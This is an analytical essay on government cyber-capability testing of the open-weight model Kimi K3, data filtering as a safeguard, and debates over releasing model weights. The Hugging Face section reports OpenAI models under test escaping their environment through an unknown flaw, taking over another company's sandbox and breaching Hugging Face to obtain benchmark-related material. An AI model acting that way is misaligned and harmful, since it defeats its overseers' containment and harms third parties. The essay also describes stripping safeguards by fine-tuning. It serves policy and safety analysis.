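Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Moonshot's own benchmark scores put the model close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leading closed models. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability that used The Last Ones and ExploitBench.

ExploitBench, which CAISI had also used on GLM-5.2, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and covers 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model earns partial credit first for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, then for reading and changing memory it shouldn't have access to. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the program run any instructions. NIST published the main results, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench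 scores to one decimal place.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole range in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had done so before, and the best two managed it six and seven times out of ten. The single success also pulls up Kimi K3's average. If one run reached step 32 and the mean was 17, the other nine averaged:

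(10 × 17 − 32) ÷ 9 ≈ 15 steps

The Decoder describes this as getting halfway through the attack, which is true of the number of steps but not of the work, because the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge. The success rate is also uncertain, because one success in ten runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Even so, the completed run is probably the most important result for a small company. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network. The range has no defenders, sets off no alarms, and contains a route its designers put there on purpose, so the result is much weaker evidence about well-defended networks.

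Kimi K3 scored zero for code execution on V8, but it solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test, which also required code execution. Moonshot's test provided a hint and covered a mixture of software instead of V8 alone. Together, the results suggest that Kimi K3 could write working exploits for some software but not for a modern browser.

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) points out that the institutes didn't name the American models they compared with Kimi K3. These models are probably newer than the ones in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, where Claude Mythos Preview had the highest ExploitBench score, 57.2%. The institutes switched off the American models' filters, as CAISI had done in that assessment, so an ordinary customer would have got less help with an attack than the institutes did. Kimi K3's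 safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network.

Moonshot's model looked much closer to the frontier on general benchmarks than on hacking. The Decoder suggests distillation as an explanation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Claude's answers would have seen few good examples of hacking. The institutes didn't test this idea, and there are simpler explanations. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned the model to do well on popular benchmarks. Moonshot may also have given it too little training on long tasks, since the model's successor became far better at exploits after more reinforcement learning.

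### What four days could change

An institute that tests a closed model before launch can report a weakness, and the company can then strengthen its safeguards. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes UK AISI working with companies in this way. A warning about an open-weight model can affect every copy only if it comes before the weights are released. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared four days before Moonshot's deadline.

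Four days is too short to retrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and test it again. Moonshot could still have postponed releasing the weights, published a less capable model or kept this one on its own servers. Neither institute could force it to do any of these, and the findings gave it little reason to, since Kimi K3 was well behind closed models already on sale. A much worse result would have been a harder test of what such an assessment can achieve.

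Moonshot went ahead and published the weights and a technical report, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The conditions TechInformed lists from the model's custom licence are commercial. Companies that sell access to the model at scale need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and big products must display its branding. There is no sign that the assessment changed the release, and Moonshot doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the assessment.

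The test was more useful to others than to the builder. Companies learned that a model able to break into a poorly defended network would soon be free to download, and that they shouldn't count on its refusals for protection. Governments got evidence at a time when, according to Shen, anxiety about Chinese open-weight models was growing in Washington. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argued that Britain shouldn't copy any new American restrictions on such models, because British start-ups depend on cheap ones, and that the UK institute's technical credibility was a better basis for policy. A finding that a model is less dangerous than its reputation can help that argument as much as an alarming finding would hurt it.

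### How the institutes got access

Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted at the launch that nobody outside Moonshot could run Kimi K3 independently until the weights came out. The institutes therefore appear to have used a hosted copy. They haven't said whether they used Moonshot's ordinary service or made a special arrangement, so the assessment can't count as evidence that Moonshot cooperated.

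This departed from CAISI's usual practice of running downloaded weights on its own servers. NIST says only that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" led the institutes to run a selective set of tests. One possible reason is limited computing capacity. Ten runs on The Last Ones can use up to a billion tokens, and Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of the launch because it couldn't meet demand. Officials also may not want to send private test questions to a company's computers. CAISI had to estimate Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which left a wider margin of error than for the other models.

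A hosted model may also behave differently from the copy that people later download. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's hosted version with a filter and the published weights on another company's servers without one. This comparison is sensible for any model released in two stages, but Agarwal also had step-by-step reasoning on for the hosted version and off for the published weights, so either change could explain a difference in the results. If the institutes used Moonshot's own service, its filter failed to stop their hacking tests, and a downloaded copy wouldn't have the filter.

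Testing through a hosted service could nonetheless become routine, because Chinese builders now often launch a model online before they publish the weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after the launch. It planned the same interval for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. An institute can test the hosted model during this time without the builder's help if it can get enough capacity. With the builder's help, it could start before the launch and examine the weights, including how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards.

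### The tests that followed

In its July study of the lag, UK AISI said it would test Kimi K3 the same way as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. The institutes updated the joint assessment on 12 August, but it is still labelled preliminary and relies on the selective set of tests. They didn't convert the results into a lag in months. No fuller report on Kimi K3 seems to have followed.

In December, UK AISI tested Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. The model matched Claude Mythos 5, and UK AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" while the ability available in open-weight models had risen. The lag is about four months if measured to the model's launch in October, and five if measured to the release of its weights. The later date is better for judging how long defenders had to prepare, because until then Moonshot could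 still monitor users and withdraw the model. The result also answers the question UK AISI left open in July, by showing that an open-weight model took only about half a year to follow the closed models' jump that spring.

There is little evidence on whether American and European builders cooperate more readily than Chinese ones on open-weight models, though they might be expected to. CAISI has tested OpenAI's gpt-oss as a comparison for DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking. Those published tests came after gpt-oss was released, when anyone could download it, so they don't show that OpenAI gave CAISI early access. OpenAI itself ran the fine-tuning attacks on gpt-oss. It is unclear whether either institute has tested two models from late 2026, Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, before or after their release.

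The way UK AISI chooses models may partly explain why Western ones are missing from its lag study. It picked GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released. A weaker model wouldn't qualify, even if its builder were willing to help.

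## Whether the projects changed either side's positions

A builder and an institute can work together, or the institute can test the builder's model, without either changing its mind about releasing weights. Evidence of a change could be an official statement that differs from earlier ones, a new practice, or a named person who now thinks differently. A change can be credited to the joint work only if it came after August 2025 and nothing else explains it better. The clearest change of view is Kyle O'Brien's, but he attributes it to something other than the joint work.

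### UK AISI's statements

UK AISI was on good terms with open builders before it published research with EleutherAI. When it released Inspect in May 2024, the institute's chair named OLMo and Pythia among the inspirations. In August 2025 it called open-weight systems the "lifeblood" of open research, which was a warmer statement of a view it already held. In the same post it warned that harmful capabilities could spread "rapidly and irreversibly". The last safeguard it listed was keeping the weights of high-risk systems private, which it thought could be a strong defence.

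In its July 2026 study of the hacking gap, UK AISI warned of a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", but it applied the phrase only to models with dangerous capabilities and listed the benefits of open weights first. The warning therefore does not clearly mark a retreat from the praise in its post the year before. Between the two posts, the minister Kanishka Narayan took a similar position in his answer to a parliamentary question about Chinese open-source models, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

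| Date | Source | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | UK AISI | Wider scrutiny, more transparency, less market concentration | Harmful capabilities spread and nobody can recall them; users can remove safeguards cheaply |
| December 2025 | Narayan | Innovation, competition, transparency | Malicious users may remove safeguards |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Privacy, low running costs, a stable base to build on, research that needs weights | Lasting misuse of dangerous models on machines nobody can monitor |

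Both UK AISI posts also state, in almost the same words, that no method guarantees safety but several together can reduce the risk.

The institute's evidence did change. In August 2025 it relied on results reported by others, which suggested that the new open models were "knocking on the door" of the best closed ones. By July 2026 it had its own measurements, which put the open models of 2025 more than half a year behind on hacking, so the earlier impression had been too generous, at least on that subject.

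The advice was also for different people. The 2025 post gave builders a list of methods and a checklist to fill in. The 2026 post was mainly a warning to defenders that they had little time to prepare, and it repeated the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to get basic security in order. It contained no request for Z.ai or DeepSeek to withhold anything. Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, had similarly warned in June that open models might soon match that spring's best closed models at hacking, as Figueiredo reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026).

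The urgency is easy to explain without a change of principle. In a September statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, cited the institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Over the 11 months between the two posts, that rate gives:

2^(11 ÷ 5) ≈ 4.6

The tasks would have become about four and a half times as long, and the newest models were ahead of that trend. If the lag of open-weight models stayed roughly constant, their tasks lengthened by a similar factor. UK AISI had always reserved its strongest warning for dangerous models, and by 2026 there were open-weight models to which that warning might apply.

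### The October hearing

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, gave evidence to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October 2026. The committee's programme for the session, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), lists him on the last of three panels, with two senior civil servants. On the panel before his, MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about how they work with the institute, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the Chinese builders were not represented. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the filtering study, was on the first panel, but he now works for an organisation called Resolution and no longer speaks for the institute.

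Sarah Edwards, a Labour member of the committee, asked a question that day related to the idea behind the filtering project. She said she wasn't clear why developers needed to train models on "everything in the world", and suggested that, for public services, models built for specific tasks would be easier to contain. O'Brien quoted her remark online. The idea of limiting what a model learns had therefore reached Parliament, but her remark isn't evidence that the study put it there.

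The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, took a firmer line than UK AISI had taken in public. It listed insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in British AI policy. The MPs worried that Chinese open-weight models were easy to adopt and hard to control once released. They also noted that UK AISI isn't a regulator and that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. These are the MPs' conclusions, so they are weak evidence of whether the institute's own view has hardened.

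### What EleutherAI wanted from the project

EleutherAI's releases are the clearest evidence of its position before the project. In 2023 it released Pythia with its data, checkpoints and optimizer states. In a 2024 report on open weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, listed EleutherAI with Meta, Google, Mistral and Ai2 among the developers that had made weights widely available.

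In August 2025 EleutherAI presented the filtering study as an extension of that work. It said it wanted to centre "the philosophical desires and technological needs of the open AI community" in discussions of safety. In practice, this meant looking for a safeguard that would still work after people downloaded and changed the model, since changing models is much of the point of open weights.

In the post, EleutherAI wrote that safeguards become more important as open-weight models approach the frontier, a view that a strong critic of open weights might welcome. But it gave the models' growing ability as the reason and didn't say that the institute had persuaded it. Biderman had also come up with the idea for the study, so EleutherAI didn't need an institute to interest it in the subject.

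EleutherAI's practice changed slightly. It withheld the documents that its filters had removed, which was unusual for a group known for publishing everything. But it also published the unfiltered baseline model, which suggests it hadn't decided that open models were safe only with the dangerous material removed, although the material here was harmless proxy knowledge and the model was weak.

In posts about the study published the same month, both partners recommended filtering, warned that it wasn't enough by itself, and asked for more public research. UK AISI also included the option of not releasing a high-risk model's weights, which EleutherAI didn't mention. The partners agreed on the experiment and its findings, but each kept its own view of what a builder should do if every safeguard falls short.

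### O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026 O'Brien, who had run the filtering and the pretraining, wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety. An attacker can fine-tune the model on the filtered-out material or put it in the prompt. The 2025 study had already reported both weaknesses, but O'Brien had changed his mind about how much they mattered.

In a footnote to the study, the team had argued that a model would offer little help to an attacker who already had a search tool, because the attacker could use the tool without it. O'Brien now thinks he relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025 and didn't think hard enough about what would come next. He gives himself as a counterexample, because he knows how to code but still gets "tremendous uplift" from a fleet of Claude agents that run his experiments day and night. By the same reasoning, an attacker who already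 has dangerous papers might gain a great deal from an agent that can work through them.

This is a good argument against the footnote, but it's one person's experience. O'Brien's agents do computer work, where they can run a program and see whether it fails. An agent can't check a step in a wet laboratory as easily, and O'Brien doesn't measure how much agents help there.

He was also unhappy with the paper's tone, which he feared had "painted a too rosy picture". The paper included many experiments and discussed the limits, but he felt its main message had been how much filtering could do. He thought it should have been that filtering stops a model from learning something but still isn't enough once an attacker has the weights. He thought his published work, taken together, had shown the risks a year earlier and called for action. He planned a longer post about the episode, partly on how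 to avoid well-meant safety research that does more harm than good.

O'Brien would call a safeguard robust only if the model could neither learn the dangerous knowledge nor reason about it when someone supplies it in a prompt. He thinks the science needed for this is missing, so spending more on known techniques won't be enough. Aggressive filtering might work for a while, but he expects it to fail as models improve. He therefore wants open-weight developers to invest heavily in tamper-resistant methods now, especially if they fear that worries about dangerous capabilities threaten the future of open models. He thinks they have only just begun to invest in filtering, the simplest method, and have "dropped the ball" on the harder ones.

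None of this turned him against open weights. He hoped open models would survive because independent safety researchers need them to study, and might also need them to do research work if access to commercial models became scarce. The safeguards on Anthropic's Fable had already begun to flag parts of his safety research, especially the analysis of how efficiently his training runs used their processors. He didn't yet know how much difference using a weaker model for those tasks would make.

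The replies to his post were mixed. One commenter had seen very little from open-model builders about filtering and asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. The question was fair, since O'Brien's only example in the discussion was Moonshot. He said one could plausibly accuse the company of "safetywashing", or using safety as marketing, because the measured effect of its filter was weak and the headlines left that out. Still, Moonshot's announcement is clearer evidence that the company took credit for filtering than that it relied on filtering as its whole defence.

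Another commenter thought the worry was misplaced, arguing that companies that advertise filtering tend to publish a poor model under the same name as their good one, to look open while giving up little. O'Brien replied that Kimi K3.1 Pro's benchmark scores made it hard to dismiss. The commenter doubted those scores and predicted that the version Moonshot was about to publish would be inconsequential. UK AISI's December test counts against that prediction, since the model matched Claude Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges.

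A third commenter had moved from pessimism about filtering to optimism, the opposite of O'Brien's shift, but gave no new reason. Some of the doubts predated the reassessment. When O'Brien announced the study in 2025, a reader objected that a clever model might work out what the filter removed.

O'Brien's earlier hopes have held up worst for hacking. In 2025 he wanted to know whether a developer could filter out offensive hacking knowledge without damaging a model's ordinary programming ability. He expected this to be difficult, but he had expected the same of biology and been wrong. Moonshot's filter, which kept the coding tasks, only slightly reduced the model's skill at writing exploits.

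### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack on its own network while UK AISI was measuring how well the model could attack one.

SecurityBuzz's *Open Secure AI Alliance Targets Security Risks Exposed by Hugging Face Breach* describes how OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the models on a benchmark in which agents find and exploit software flaws. The models inferred that Hugging Face might have material related to the benchmark and tried to get it. They escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in its package server, took over another company's code sandbox, and from there reached Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

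Hugging Face's staff first used commercial models to analyse the attack, but the safeguards on some of them blocked parts of the work because they couldn't reliably distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the staff did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines, which meant the stolen passwords and other evidence stayed within the company.

On 27 July Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that shares open tools for protecting software and AI agents. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* presented the intrusion as proof that defenders need capable models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. The alliance asked governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It accepted that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, but argued that closed models carry similar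 risks. Nvidia also contributed NOOA, a framework that makes agents easier to test, trace and audit, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

EleutherAI wasn't among the partners listed in GamesBeat's *AI industry forms Open Secure AI Alliance for safety*, which carried the launch announcement. By October, Nvidia had expanded its own list to more than 100 names, and it described EleutherAI and many other later additions as "inaugural" partners. The October list is the best dated evidence of EleutherAI's position a year after the filtering study. EleutherAI had joined a campaign against blanket restrictions on open models, so working with UK AISI evidently hadn't led it to favour them. Joining doesn't mean that EleutherAI agrees with every line of the alliance's statement, and opposing blanket restrictions is compatible with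 supporting narrower ones.

The intrusion supports part of the alliance's case. Hugging Face needed a model that wouldn't refuse to analyze attack material, and it needed to keep that material on its own computers. A closed company could meet the first need by verifying customers and relaxing the filters for trusted defenders. The second need is harder to meet unless the defender has the model's weights, because the evidence would still have to go to someone else's computers.

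But the same permissiveness helps attackers. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 had kept building browser exploits without refusing, and a model that refused might have been less useful to Hugging Face. One successful defence can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from such a model. In a discussion O'Brien started about this balance, a commenter argued that current models find and patch a flaw more easily than they turn it into a working attack, which would favour defenders. The commenter added that most attacks hit systems nobody is seriously trying to protect, so attackers gain the advantage there by default when attacks improve.

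The case also provides little evidence about how quickly builders should release their best models. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models on UK AISI's narrow hacking tasks but was still good enough for the investigation. Defenders might therefore get much of what the alliance wants even if builders always waited a while before publishing weights.

### Moonshot's release rule

Moonshot went some way towards such a policy in October 2026, when it said it wouldn't publish weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability. This changed its stated position, but how much it changes Moonshot's conduct depends on whether the company ever withholds weights because of the rule.

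The rule probably hasn't changed Moonshot's behavior so far. Its models have usually trailed the best closed ones by more than the required three months, so the company could comply without changing anything. Kimi K3, released in July, was well behind the leading closed models and would probably have complied too. A better test will come if Moonshot catches up, because following the rule would then mean giving up the attention that comes with publishing the strongest model.

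The filtering was a bigger change, since Moonshot accepted extra work and a lower score on its own exploit test. Z.ai also changed its practice when it delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August.

Nvidia's list of alliance members includes neither company, nor DeepSeek or Alibaba. The alliance's founding example is a Chinese model, but the Chinese builders aren't part of its campaign. They have meanwhile taken steps that the alliance, in its statement, recommends only in general terms as "strong safeguards" and "rigorous evaluation". Builders can evidently commit publicly to openness and still be cautious about particular releases, and neither proves that builders as a group have moved closer to the institutes or further away.

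### Other explanations for the changes

Stronger models explain more of the changes in position than any other cause. O'Brien says that using agents changed his mind. UK AISI issued its warnings after the hacking ability of closed models rose sharply in April 2026, and Moonshot acted after extra training made its model much better at exploits. Most of the changes came about a year after August 2025, and some of the clearest came from companies that had no part in the project. Changes caused mainly by the collaboration should have come sooner and been strongest among the people involved.

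The joint work still played a role in O'Brien's case, though a smaller one. His experiments had shown him where filtering fails, so when agents improved he knew which of his assumptions no longer held. He and the institute's researchers had published those weaknesses together, so this was not a case of a builder adopting an institute's view.

Security incidents could explain some of the timing. They clearly prompted the alliance, and in September Narayan told Parliament that agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI itself. The committee's inquiry followed in October. But Strait warned about open models on 4 June, the month before the Hugging Face intrusion, so the incidents can't explain his warning. The models that broke into Hugging Face were closed, so their behaviour is a reason to worry about agents in general,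 and only indirectly a reason to restrict open weights.

Commercial interest matters most for the alliance. Nvidia sells the processors on which people run open models, and Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* connects the launch with Nvidia's ambitions to supply the wider platform. Three days before the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter from 25 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, that urged Washington not to over-restrict open weights, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they improve because nobody can revoke or update the weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). UK AISI makes a similar argument. A company's statement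 in favour of its own business is weak evidence that anyone has been persuaded, though commercial interest doesn't make either side's argument wrong.

The explanation works less well for EleutherAI, a non-profit that had given its models away for years before the alliance existed. Its membership seems consistent with the position it already held.

The effect of national policy is harder to separate from that of the projects. In its 2024 report, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It wanted the government to collect evidence and keep the option open. The alliance began two years later, while Washington was debating how and whether to restrict open models, according to Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026). Builders facing possible restrictions have a reason to show that they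 take safety seriously, even if they haven't changed their minds about it. China's proposed export controls on AI that generates malware gave Moonshot a further reason. O'Brien appeals to the same self-interest when he warns builders that the future of open models may depend on better safeguards.

### What to do when safeguards fail

By late 2026 the two sides agreed on many methods. UK AISI and EleutherAI both support filtering and more work on tamper resistance. The alliance wants governments to fund shared evaluation frameworks, attack simulators and red-teaming tools. UK AISI already builds tools of this kind and gives Inspect away for free.

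This agreement doesn't settle whether to release a particular model, and better evidence may even sharpen the disagreement. If O'Brien is right that filtering can't hold back a determined attacker, the obvious next step on UK AISI's 2025 list for a high-risk model is to keep the weights private. A builder can accept the same finding but decide to keep releasing while it improves the safeguards, because it thinks the benefits to defenders and researchers are worth the remaining risk. To reach the same decision from that finding, the two sides would also have to agree on how much a given model adds to what attackers can already do and how much harm is acceptable.

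An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press discussed this problem in the American debate over whether a government risk review should cover open-weight models. Critics call such a review pointless because the government would test a model with its safeguards in place, while an attacker would use it without them. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, illustrated the danger by asking a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. But the criticism applies only to a review that tests the model as released. In 2025, UK AISI had recommended that testers also fine-tune a model as an attacker would, and measure the worst it can do, before its builder decides whether to publish it.

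Thinking Machines Lab, a company led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati and a partner in the alliance, has proposed a way to tie the release decision to the evidence. Its plan, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, begins with monitored access through the company's own service and ends with a full release, according to SmarterX, an AI education company. Access widens only when the evidence supports it. UK AISI had included staged deployment in its list a year earlier, but this does not prove that it influenced the plan, since closed companies have long released products in stages. Under the plan, a bad enough test result could keep the weights private, a commitment that neither EleutherAI's post nor the alliance's statement contains.
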